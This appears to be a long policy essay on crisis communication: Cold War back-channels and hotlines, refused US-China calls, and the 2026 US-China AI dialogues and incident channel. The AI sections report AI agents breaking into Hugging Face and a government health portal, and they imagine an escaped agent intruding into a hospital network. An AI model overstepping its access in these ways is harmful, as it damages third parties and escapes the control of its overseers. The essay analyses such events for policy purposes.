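Someone who knew Khrushchev could also help the president judge him, without carrying any messages. Llewellyn Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and had spent much time with the Soviet leader. On October 27 the president doubted that Khrushchev could still settle for a promise not to invade Cuba after publicly asking for the removal of the Jupiters. Thompson disagreed, because he thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion.

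The Soviet documents suggest he was right. Khrushchev had proposed that bargain to the Presidium two days earlier, and he apparently settled for it before he heard about the private promise on Turkey. In his October 28 message, which the State Department quotes, he said he regarded the president's statement that there would be no invasion "with respect and trust."

It is less certain how much of this insight came from personal acquaintance. Khrushchev had suggested the same terms in his private letter, which anyone in the room could read. Stern notes in another version of his article for the History News Network that some participants and scholars credit Thompson with the idea of answering that letter and setting aside the demand about Turkey, while others credit Bundy or Edwin Martin, an assistant secretary of state. Thompson's experience may have made the argument more convincing, but the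 president was not fully convinced and sent his brother to offer to remove the Jupiters as well.

### What a private meeting added

The October 27 meeting allowed exchanges that a public letter could not have. Dobrynin could ask about Turkey and get an answer that the Turkish government and NATO would not hear. When Robert Kennedy said that the deadline was "a request, and not an ultimatum," Dobrynin replied that his government would never accept an ultimatum, and neither had to press the point. These exchanges required privacy and some tact on both sides, but not friendship. Four days earlier, Kennedy had accused the Soviet government, and Dobrynin himself, of misleading him.

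The relationship that mattered most was between John and Robert Kennedy. Dobrynin did not doubt that Robert spoke for the president, whereas Feklisov had to keep asking whether Scali spoke for the White House. Stern observes that a less trusted attorney general would probably not have attended the secret meetings. A well-known envoy with a written mandate might have carried the same authority, but his mission would have been harder to keep secret.

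Earlier contact between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin did help in a smaller way. Dobrynin told Moscow that he had never seen Kennedy so upset, and that Kennedy had not tried to pick fights "as he usually does." Dobrynin could make that comparison only because they had met before.

Bolshakov's channel also left a useful precedent. When Robert Kennedy refused to put the understanding about the Jupiter missiles in writing, he reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier oral promise about Thailand. Bolshakov had carried the request to withdraw American troops from there. Neither side was using him by the time Kennedy cited the promise, but Dobrynin could still rely on it as a precedent because the president had withdrawn the troops.

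## Hotlines compared with personal relationships

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin could meet within an hour or two because both were in Washington, but messages between the two capitals took much longer. Jack Matlock, who worked at the American embassy in Moscow during the missile crisis, told The World (2013) that translating a whole message could take around two hours. The embassy then had to encode and transmit it. Khrushchev's private letter of October 26 left Moscow in the afternoon and reached Washington at least seven hours later, in the late afternoon local time.

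The two governments responded by setting up a hotline, a permanent link between offices rather than particular people. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, a scholar of nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested it to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the talks stalled until after the crisis.

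The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and teletype machines at both ends printed the messages. The negotiators chose text over a telephone because they feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation. As a result, the leaders could not hear each other's tone of voice, which people who know each other often use to judge what the other means.

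### Two wars in the Middle East

The Moscow-Washington hotline had its first serious test on June 5, 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had never met. In February 1965 the United States had bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting its capital, and he did not write to Johnson for the next two years (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). He did not answer Johnson's last letter before the war.

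Kosygin's first hotline message arrived at 7:59 a.m. Washington time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Johnson replied at 8:57, according to the archive's notes to *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ* (1967). Maranzani writes that technicians had tested the line every hour since 1963, but it ended at the Pentagon. The website The Liberty Incident reports that the defense secretary had it extended to the White House during the war.

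The two sides sent 20 messages in six days. The clearest benefit came on June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained that the American forces heading for the ship were going only to investigate. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

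The hotline worked less well for negotiation because the governments using it were slow, even though the cable was fast. On June 6, the Soviet leadership sent its ceasefire terms about ten hours after deciding on them. Johnson's answer reached Moscow at 6:43 p.m., 43 minutes after the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had begun meeting.

On June 10 Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threats in his replies, though he ordered American warships closer to Syria. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, and Kosygin contacted the Syrian government for him because the United States no longer had an embassy in Syria. The fighting ended that day. The exchange probably made a clash less likely, but Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, points out that Israel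 had also finished capturing the Golan Heights and was prepared to stop.

Their successors, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, had exchanged 55 messages and met at two summits before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. At the first summit, Nixon agreed to see Brezhnev alone although his secretary of state had warned him against it. The two leaders exchanged 30 messages that October, only eight of them over the hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster.

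Brezhnev first used the hotline on October 23, to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. Nixon quickly promised to save the agreement, but the fighting went on. The next day the Soviet Union threatened to send troops on its own, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear ones, to DEFCON 3. Brezhnev waited eight hours for Nixon's answer to his threat. Late on October 26 he used the hotline again. Nixon replied at 1 a.m. and wrote again seven hours later to say that Israel had let supplies through to a surrounded Egyptian army. By then the Soviet Union had backed down and the ceasefire had largely taken hold, so these messages helped more with the aftermath than with the dangerous part of the crisis.

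In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon argue that the hotline created temporary trust between leaders. By using a private channel reserved for emergencies, each leader invited the other to act as if they trusted each other. Simon and Simon cite Kosygin's change of tone in 1967. In a letter of May 27 he had blamed Johnson personally for whatever Israel might do, but in his first hotline message he wrote of a duty shared by all great powers.

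An earlier article by Simon and Simon makes this reading doubtful. They suspected that Soviet officials had drafted the first message before the war began, to gain time while Egypt and Syria fought. If so, its friendlier tone is poor evidence of trust. They also acknowledge that they selected their cases by outcome, since both crises ended without a superpower war.

### American calls that China did not answer

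The United States and China announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on another between their defense ministries in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. The Standard reports that to use the military link, one side requests a call or video conference, and the other decides whether to accept.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The presidential link already existed, but neither side used it. Pacific Forum (2022) reports that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The American Foreign Policy Council writes that the American ambassador waited 12 hours to see anyone from the Chinese foreign ministry. Both figures can be right, since the ministry could have met the ambassador while senior officials were still refusing calls.

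The defense link also failed in February 2023. Within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon said Wei declined the call (Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, 2023). Austin and Wei had already met twice in 2022, in Singapore and in Cambodia.

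Several explanations for the silence concern the Chinese system and have little to do with personal relationships. The American Foreign Policy Council argues that nobody in the Chinese military will pick up without the Communist Party's authorization. Victor Cha, a former White House official, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Chinese officers want to avoid blame and don't want to carry bad news to the top. American officials quoted in Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying* described a strategic motive as well. They said Beijing thinks crisis lines make American patrols near its coast look legitimate, and that it prefers to keep its own intentions unclear.

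A Chinese general who liked his American counterpart would still need permission to answer a call. Friendship might make him more willing to ask, but asking would be a personal risk.

### General Milley's calls to General Li

China did take part in two earlier calls, on October 30, 2020, and January 8, 2021, between General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, and General Li Zuocheng of the Chinese military. A photograph in Task & Purpose (2021) shows the two meeting in Beijing in August 2016, and CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) lists conversations in December 2019 and April 2020. Their tie was weak, and most of their known contact was official.

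Milley described the calls to a Senate committee in September 2021 (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). Intelligence had suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley said he was certain that President Donald Trump did not intend one, and that his task was to tell Li so. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, ordered the October call. Eight people sat in, and Milley reported on the conversation within 30 minutes.

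On December 31, the Chinese side asked for the second call. A Pentagon official held a preliminary call on January 6, and Milley spoke to Li on January 8 with 11 people present. He then told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the call. His opening statement does not mention telling Trump.

The controversy began with *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) reports that the book described the calls as secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China first if ordered to attack. AP's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021) reports that some members of Congress accused him of exceeding his authority and wanted President Joe Biden to dismiss him. Biden stood by him. Milley told the House that he would not tip off an enemy about an actual American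 plan.

The conversations are hard to call secret because so many people listened in, and Milley offered Congress his phone logs and emails. The alleged promise is more serious. A private assurance may persuade a counterpart because it goes beyond what an official is allowed to say, but it is dangerous to the official's own government for the same reason.

The testimony contains little about friendship. Milley said Defense Department guidance required him to talk to the Chinese, so his successor would have had the same duty. His earlier talks with Li may have made the reassurance more believable, but nothing in the testimony shows how Li took it or whether China changed its plans. The second call came eight days after China asked for it, even though the two men already knew each other.

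### Whether a hotline needs a relationship

Miller quotes part of a sentence from an analysis of nuclear risks, that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end." The full sentence is weaker, requiring only that each side trust the other to want to resolve the crisis and to take the steps they have agreed on. Enemies can have this kind of trust even if they have never met.

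| Officials | Earlier contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kosygin and Johnson, June 1967 | A few letters, no meeting | Johnson replied within about an hour |
| Brezhnev and Nixon, October 1973 | Two summits and 55 messages | Both used the line, but their trust broke down during the war |
| Li and Milley, 2020 and 2021 | At least one meeting and two calls | Both calls took place |
| Wei and Austin, February 2023 | Two meetings | Wei declined the call |

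The 1967 war shows that a hotline can work between people who have no personal relationship, and the balloon incident shows that having met does not guarantee that a call will be answered. These cases fit better with what each side wanted at the time. In 1967, Kosygin's allies were losing, and only Washington could restrain Israel. Chinese leaders feared an attack in 2020 and had good reason to listen to Milley, whereas in 2023 a call would have required Wei to explain an embarrassing balloon. Chatham House recommends emergency channels for AI crises, modeled on the Moscow–Washington line, but the Chinese refusals suggest that installing a channel is easier than getting the other side to answer.

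A closer relationship than Austin and Wei's might still have helped. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, on whose work Simon and Simon draw, found that private sessions at the 1985 Geneva summit were essential to the trust between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Simon and Simon also think that trust based on experience withstands more pressure than the trust a hotline provides. Their two cases give this little support, since the leaders who knew each other well went through a nuclear alert and the strangers did not. Simon and Simon partly blame Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. He distrusted Brezhnev and handled much of the crisis while Watergate distracted Nixon. They think Nixon would have read Brezhnev's threat differently. That is plausible, and it suggests that personal ties do little good when someone else is making the decisions.

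A hotline carries more authority than a personal relationship, because everyone knows whose office is at the other end, but it is worse at establishing who is typing. Before sending his first message in 1967, Kosygin asked several times whether Johnson was there in person. People who know each other's voices can settle that in seconds by telephone.

Neither a hotline nor a personal relationship guarantees that the speaker is telling the truth. Johnson denied over the hotline that American forces had joined the war against Egypt, and Kosygin repeated the denial to Egypt's ambassador. But he could also rely on Soviet intelligence, which had noticed nothing unusual. A friend's word would have needed the same check, as the Kennedys learned from Bolshakov's false assurances about Cuba.

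Personal contact can also be slower than a hotline. On June 10, 1967, the KGB officer Boris Sedov had lunch with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, to sound him out about how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened. The lunch might have yielded a franker answer than any written message, but it could not have influenced the decision because the leaders had nearly settled the matter over the hotline by the time the two men met.

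The hotline's greatest advantage is that it outlasts the people who set it up. Kennedy was killed less than three months after it opened, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Neither had used it in a crisis. In 1967, Johnson and Kosygin had a working line but almost none of the understanding that Kennedy and Khrushchev had reached after the Cuban missile crisis.

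## US–China dialogues on AI as channels for a crisis

Donald Trump called the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "my friend" when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The benefit of such a friendship ends when either man leaves office, but the channel for AI incidents that their governments had agreed to set up two months earlier could outlast both men's time in power. Researchers and former officials from the two countries had also been meeting privately about AI since 2019.

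### The unofficial dialogues

Track two talks are private meetings between non-officials of different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began track two talks on AI and national security in 2019. The leading participants were John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China. Both knew people who could give a government orders, though they could not do so themselves. The two institutions have met repeatedly since and have produced a glossary of AI terms, so that each side knows what the other means by them.

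The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mostly scientists, including some from outside the US and China. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among the founders. The group met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, and issued a joint statement each time. The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice the participants called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

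Five to ten months passed between these meetings, so participants with no other contact probably have only weak ties. But some participants are close to government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who took part in the Beijing meeting, has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

Other talks mix officials and outsiders. *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (News, 2026) reports that the US-China Political Dialogue met in Beijing on November 12, 2026. The meeting was not specifically about AI. The Americans came from political parties, business and foreign policy circles, and the Chinese from government agencies, think tanks and universities. The head of the Communist Party's international department spoke for the Chinese side. Participants in such meetings can reach decision-makers more easily than most scientists can, but are less free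 to depart from the official position.

### Official talks since 2024

In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

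Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech news site Centrum.cz mentions this agreement in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

The next official talks were between people who already negotiated with each other about trade. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed AI for the first time in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade consultations. A Commerce Ministry spokesman gave this account in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. On September 20, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides kept the dispute over exports of advanced chips out of the discussion.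 Trump and Xi approved a channel within a week.

This was much faster than the six months between the 2023 agreement and the Geneva meeting, though the comparison is unfair because the leaders agreed in September only that a channel should exist, whereas officials met in Geneva. An existing working relationship may have helped, since Bessent and He did not have to find counterparts or arrange a separate meeting. The two presidents also had a summit scheduled that week and presumably wanted something to announce.

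The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They would also start a "China-US AI Dialogue" about the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next round in November. The White House described the same two results but replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which it said the leaders had agreed to use. It called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

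The details both governments left out matter more than the difference in names. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked "who sits at each end." Until the governments answer that question, nobody can build a relationship with the person who will respond on the other side.

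### The exchange due in November

On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to a brief item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed November 27 as the date and were settling the agenda and participants.

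Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against its risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That agreement goes well beyond the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

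It is unclear whether the planned dialogue took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. The article does not mention a session on November 27. If the two presidents' talk about AI counts as the promised exchange, it happened on time, but nobody has publicly confirmed a working session between the two teams.

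The trade side of the same arrangement kept working in the meantime. A new trade council met by video on November 13, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. Bessent's and He's teams could evidently still reach each other, so a lack of contact probably does not explain the uncertainty about AI. New American limits on remote access to advanced chips, announced on November 16, may have made AI more awkward to discuss.

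### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

The usual precedent for track two is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its admirers credit it with helping to bring about several treaties.

The talks on banning nuclear tests are one of the best cases for Pugwash's influence. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for secret underground explosions, and the Soviet government suspected that they would spy. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments that would record tremors without a foreign crew. Documents show that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in favor of these "black boxes" on December 19, about three months after the scientists suggested them.

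But the black boxes did not lead to the test ban that the two countries signed in 1963, which left out underground tests and so needed neither the instruments nor the inspectors.

Informal contacts also did some damage in the same negotiations by making an offer seem firmer than it was, as with Bolshakov's report about the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev concluded from private conversations between American and Soviet representatives that the United States would accept as few as two to four inspections a year, when the official American position was eight to ten. The Americans involved included Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960. Khrushchev felt cheated when Kennedy held out for more inspections.

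The history of missile defense is harder to interpret. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defenses against missiles would drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin still rejected this argument when he met Johnson in June 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses. Soviet scientists who had heard the argument from people they respected may have helped persuade their leaders. But those leaders also had other reasons to sign, since the defenses were expensive and unreliable and the treaty held back an American system they had reason to fear.

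### Whether the AI dialogues caused an official step

No comparable document links the AI dialogues to either of the main agreements. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons followed five years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI, so the talks could have influenced it. But the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Ordinary diplomacy is therefore enough to explain why the Americans asked. The talks could still have helped persuade China to agree, for instance if a Chinese participant had assured officials that the request was not a trick. Evidence for that would have to come from Chinese records or from the participants.

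The scientists who met in Venice had called for emergency agreements two years before the governments agreed on the incident channel. A more immediate cause of the agreement is that AI agents had begun breaking into other people's computers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models that penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face, and another that breached an Australian government health data portal. Officials could have learned from the news that summer, without a track two dialogue, that they might have to explain such an incident to Beijing.

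Track two participants have some contact with the official process. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, interviewed a core participant in the US–China track two talks, along with people from outside them. Its article in 华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reports that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said there had been very little time in September, so the governments had left the specific questions for November. That would have been a good time for outside experts to offer a prepared text, but the article does not report that anyone did.

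Researchers could convincingly test whether the dialogues contributed to an agreement by comparing the wording of official drafts with earlier track two documents, or by finding a memo in which an official credits a participant with an idea. Attendance lists could show which officials had taken part in the dialogues before they entered government. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think the dialogues made agreement somewhat easier, but not to credit them with a particular agreement.

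### What the ties could do in a crisis

Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described to VOA what an official warning would require:

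1. Each government needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents to it.
2. The two governments have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each probably needs technical staff for the job.

If any of these is missing, the quickest explanation of how the agent escaped and how to recognize its activity might come from an engineer at the company who knows a Chinese researcher. But the engineer's employer might forbid the call, and the Chinese researcher would still have to find an official willing to listen. In the Cuban missile crisis, Feklisov's report lay in the KGB chairman's office for four hours, even though he was the agency's own officer in Washington.

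Someone who has known the engineer for years may also believe her when she says that the break-in was an accident, but she may be honest and still be wrong. Dobrynin sincerely denied that there were missiles in Cuba because his government had not told him about them, and an engineer may know nothing about her government's secret cyber operations. An honest expert could also be wrong about what an AI system can do. Xue Lan warned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, The Free Press Journal reports.

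The dialogues may be most useful for preparing agreements. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft was ready years before governments had the political will to adopt it, and informal discussions alongside the negotiations let countries explore ideas without commitment. For AI, even the definition of an incident is unsettled. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites would be a likely reason for a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that did no damage would count as an incident by Triolo's standard but perhaps not by Chan's.

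Experts could work through such cases long before a crisis. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has urged the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Yuyuan Tantian's list of topics for November includes the same questions, along with deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report.

No researcher can promise that a government will hold back its forces, restrict a company or accept an explanation. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, communication should quickly reach the two leaders. An unofficial contact might then help interpret a technical detail, but a message that falsely appeared to have a government's authority could do harm, as in 1962.

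### Access, signaling and intelligence

A fair objection to these dialogues is that they depend on political favor. A Chinese professor allowed to attend a conference in a calm year may lose that permission during a confrontation, just when his contacts would be valuable. China has left calls on official military lines unanswered during confrontations, and private citizens have less protection than generals if they take a call without approval.

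One answer is to keep several channels open. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, but that his state could start building trust and rules with China first. This could preserve some contacts when relations between the two governments are bad, though California officials cannot speak for the American military. Chatham House also points to the WannaCry attack of 2017, when malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and informal contacts between companies and British officials helped the response. Those people were on the same side, so their experience is weak evidence that American and Chinese experts could do the same while their governments suspected each other of an attack.

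A government can also use participants to send signals. Yuyuan Tantian's article may be an example, since it told American readers what China wanted from the next round without committing the Foreign Ministry to anything. Participants may repeat an official line because they believe it or because they have to. The talks are still useful for learning what the other government wants people to hear, but a friendly tone is poor evidence of friendly intentions. Chinese state media described both the September trade talks and the November political dialogue as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and A News.

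Both sides can also use the meetings to gather intelligence, as Scali and Feklisov did over lunch. A researcher who explains how a model escaped its controls may reveal how her company built it or how someone else could attack it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Track two groups can reduce the risk by keeping to subjects that don't require sharing secrets, such as definitions and the threshold for a warning. This works much less well during an actual incident, because the details that would show the break-in was an accident may be the ones a company or government least wants to share.

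## Organizational networks after 9/11 and Hurricane Katrina

Contacts between Washington and Beijing involve a few dozen people, and researchers can often find out when two of them first met. A large disaster brings together thousands of responders from organizations that may never have worked with one another, and nobody keeps a full list of who spoke to whom. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers have reconstructed some of these contacts from radio transcripts and official reports. Their work helps test whether responders coordinate by turning to people they already know or by forming new ties wherever they are working.

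### How researchers reconstruct a response network

A map of a response network shows people or organizations as points, with a link between any two that had contact. Researchers find these links mainly in radio transcripts, situation reports and news articles. Radio transcripts record contacts as they happen. In situation reports, emergency agencies regularly summarize conditions, losses and current tasks for their staff and partners. News articles may include small private groups that the agencies overlook, but they concentrate on events that interest the public.

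If a situation report mentions that a county rescue team flew in a Coast Guard helicopter, the researcher draws a link between the county and the Coast Guard. The link would look the same if the two had exchanged one phone call or worked side by side for a week. It doesn't show whether they had met before, how long the flight took to arrange, or whether it saved anyone. A missing link is also ambiguous, because two organizations may have cooperated without anyone recording it.

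The measured size of the network depends on the records used and on what researchers count as an organization. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007) reports that the disaster researcher Louise Comfort counted more than 500 organizations in the response to Katrina. *Interorganizational Collaboration in the Hurricane Katrina Response*, by Butts, Acton and Marcum, reports 1,577. They listed a team or local office separately if it made its own decisions, which raises the total.

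Comfort and Naim Kapucu also studied the organizations that responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. Butts and colleagues report that this and similar research commonly found that responding organizations varied widely in size and purpose, that some had far more contacts than others, and that the pattern of contacts kept changing. These findings don't show whether the best-connected organizations had their contacts before the disaster.

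### Radio coordinators on September 11

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, tunnels and a commuter railway, had its own police and maintenance staff at the World Trade Center. After The New York Times sued it in 2003 for its records of the attack, the agency released transcripts of its radio traffic. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts (2008), in *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster*, analyzed 17 of them, each covering one radio channel from when the first plane struck at 8:46 a.m. Police and security officers used nine of the channels, and staff without emergency training, such as elevator mechanics and railway workers, used the other eight.

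The researchers worked out who was speaking to whom in 15,830 transmissions, using names, call signs and the flow of conversation. They left out messages addressed to everyone. A second person checked a random sample of 200 judgments and agreed with 190.

Much of the coordination consisted of simple tasks. An operations worker told colleagues to meet at the corner of Church and Liberty Streets. When the group had to move, someone chose a new place and told those who had not heard. After headquarters ordered all traffic into New York to stop, an officer at the Lincoln Tunnel called another unit to make sure it had understood the order.

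The researchers counted someone as a coordinator if he or she ranked in roughly the top tenth of a channel on two measures, degree and betweenness. Degree is the number of people with whom someone exchanged messages. Betweenness is how often someone lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. If Ana talks to Ben, Carla and Dev, and those three never talk to one another, Ana has a degree of three and lies between all three pairs of the others. If the three also talk among themselves, her degree is still three, but her betweenness falls to zero because nobody needs her to pass on a message.

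They then checked whether each coordinator had a formal coordinating role by looking for words such as "command", "desk" or "dispatcher" in the names that people used on the radio. They classified coordinators with such a role as "institutionalized" and the rest as "emergent".

| Role before the attack | Coordinators | Other participants | Share who became coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal coordinating role | 24 | 73 | 24.7% |
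| No formal coordinating role | 161 | 1,724 | 8.5% |

People with a formal role were almost three times as likely as others to become coordinators. But they made up less than 5 percent of all participants, so only 24 of the 185 coordinators (13 percent) had a formal role. The proportion was higher on the police and security channels (19 percent) than on the others (10 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

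The coding probably overstates the number of emergent coordinators. A foreman whom colleagues called by his first name would count as having no formal role, even if directing them was his job. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts also had no recordings from before the attack, so they could not check whether the same people dominated radio communication on ordinary days.

An emergent coordinator can rely on old relationships. Almost everyone on a given channel belonged to the same group of staff, and in the operations transcript they call one another John, Jerry and Frank. A mechanic who told his colleagues where to gather may have had no official authority, but he had probably worked with them for years. The study is good evidence against plans that depend on naming the key people in advance, but it doesn't show that strangers coordinated the response. It also had no measure of performance, so it could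 not show whether groups with emergent coordinators got out faster.

On September 11, ferries, tugboats and private vessels evacuated several hundred thousand people from Lower Manhattan without a plan for an operation of that size. The evacuation is a well-known example of successful improvisation, but crews who worked in the same harbor may already have known one another. Comparing local crews with those from farther away could help show how much acquaintance mattered, although the local crews would also have known the harbor's piers and currents better.

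### The Incident Command System

American emergency services have a standard procedure, the Incident Command System, intended to let strangers work together. California's fire agencies designed it after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. Crews from different agencies had no common vocabulary or radio system during those fires, and they often worked at cross-purposes. The system sets up a temporary hierarchy for all the organizations at an emergency.

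An incident commander leads the response and usually oversees four sections: operations, logistics, planning, and finance and administration. If several agencies have major responsibilities, their commanders can form a unified command and make decisions together. Everyone uses the same terms, and the command normally issues a new plan each day. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security required all federal responders, and state and local responders that received federal emergency funds, to use the system.

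In principle, a firefighter from another county can arrive, find the commander and start work without knowing anybody. Moynihan used official reviews and interviews from several emergencies to examine whether the command system works this way in practice. He concluded that it also depends on trust, because the responding organizations remain largely independent and the commander's authority over them is temporary.

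His best evidence comes from the attack on the Pentagon on September 11. James Schwartz, an assistant chief of the Arlington County Fire Department in Virginia, took command within minutes. Fire departments from elsewhere in Virginia and from Washington, D.C., knew the Incident Command System and received the same instruction to report to a point near the building. The Virginia crews reported there and joined Schwartz's command, but the Washington crews drove past and in effect set up a separate command.

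Moynihan compares this to a natural experiment and thinks the most obvious explanation is that only the Virginia departments had close working relationships with Arlington. Both groups responded to the same attack, so its size cannot explain the difference. However, the Virginia crews may also have had more practice taking orders from Arlington. Moynihan does not estimate how much time was lost because of the separate command.

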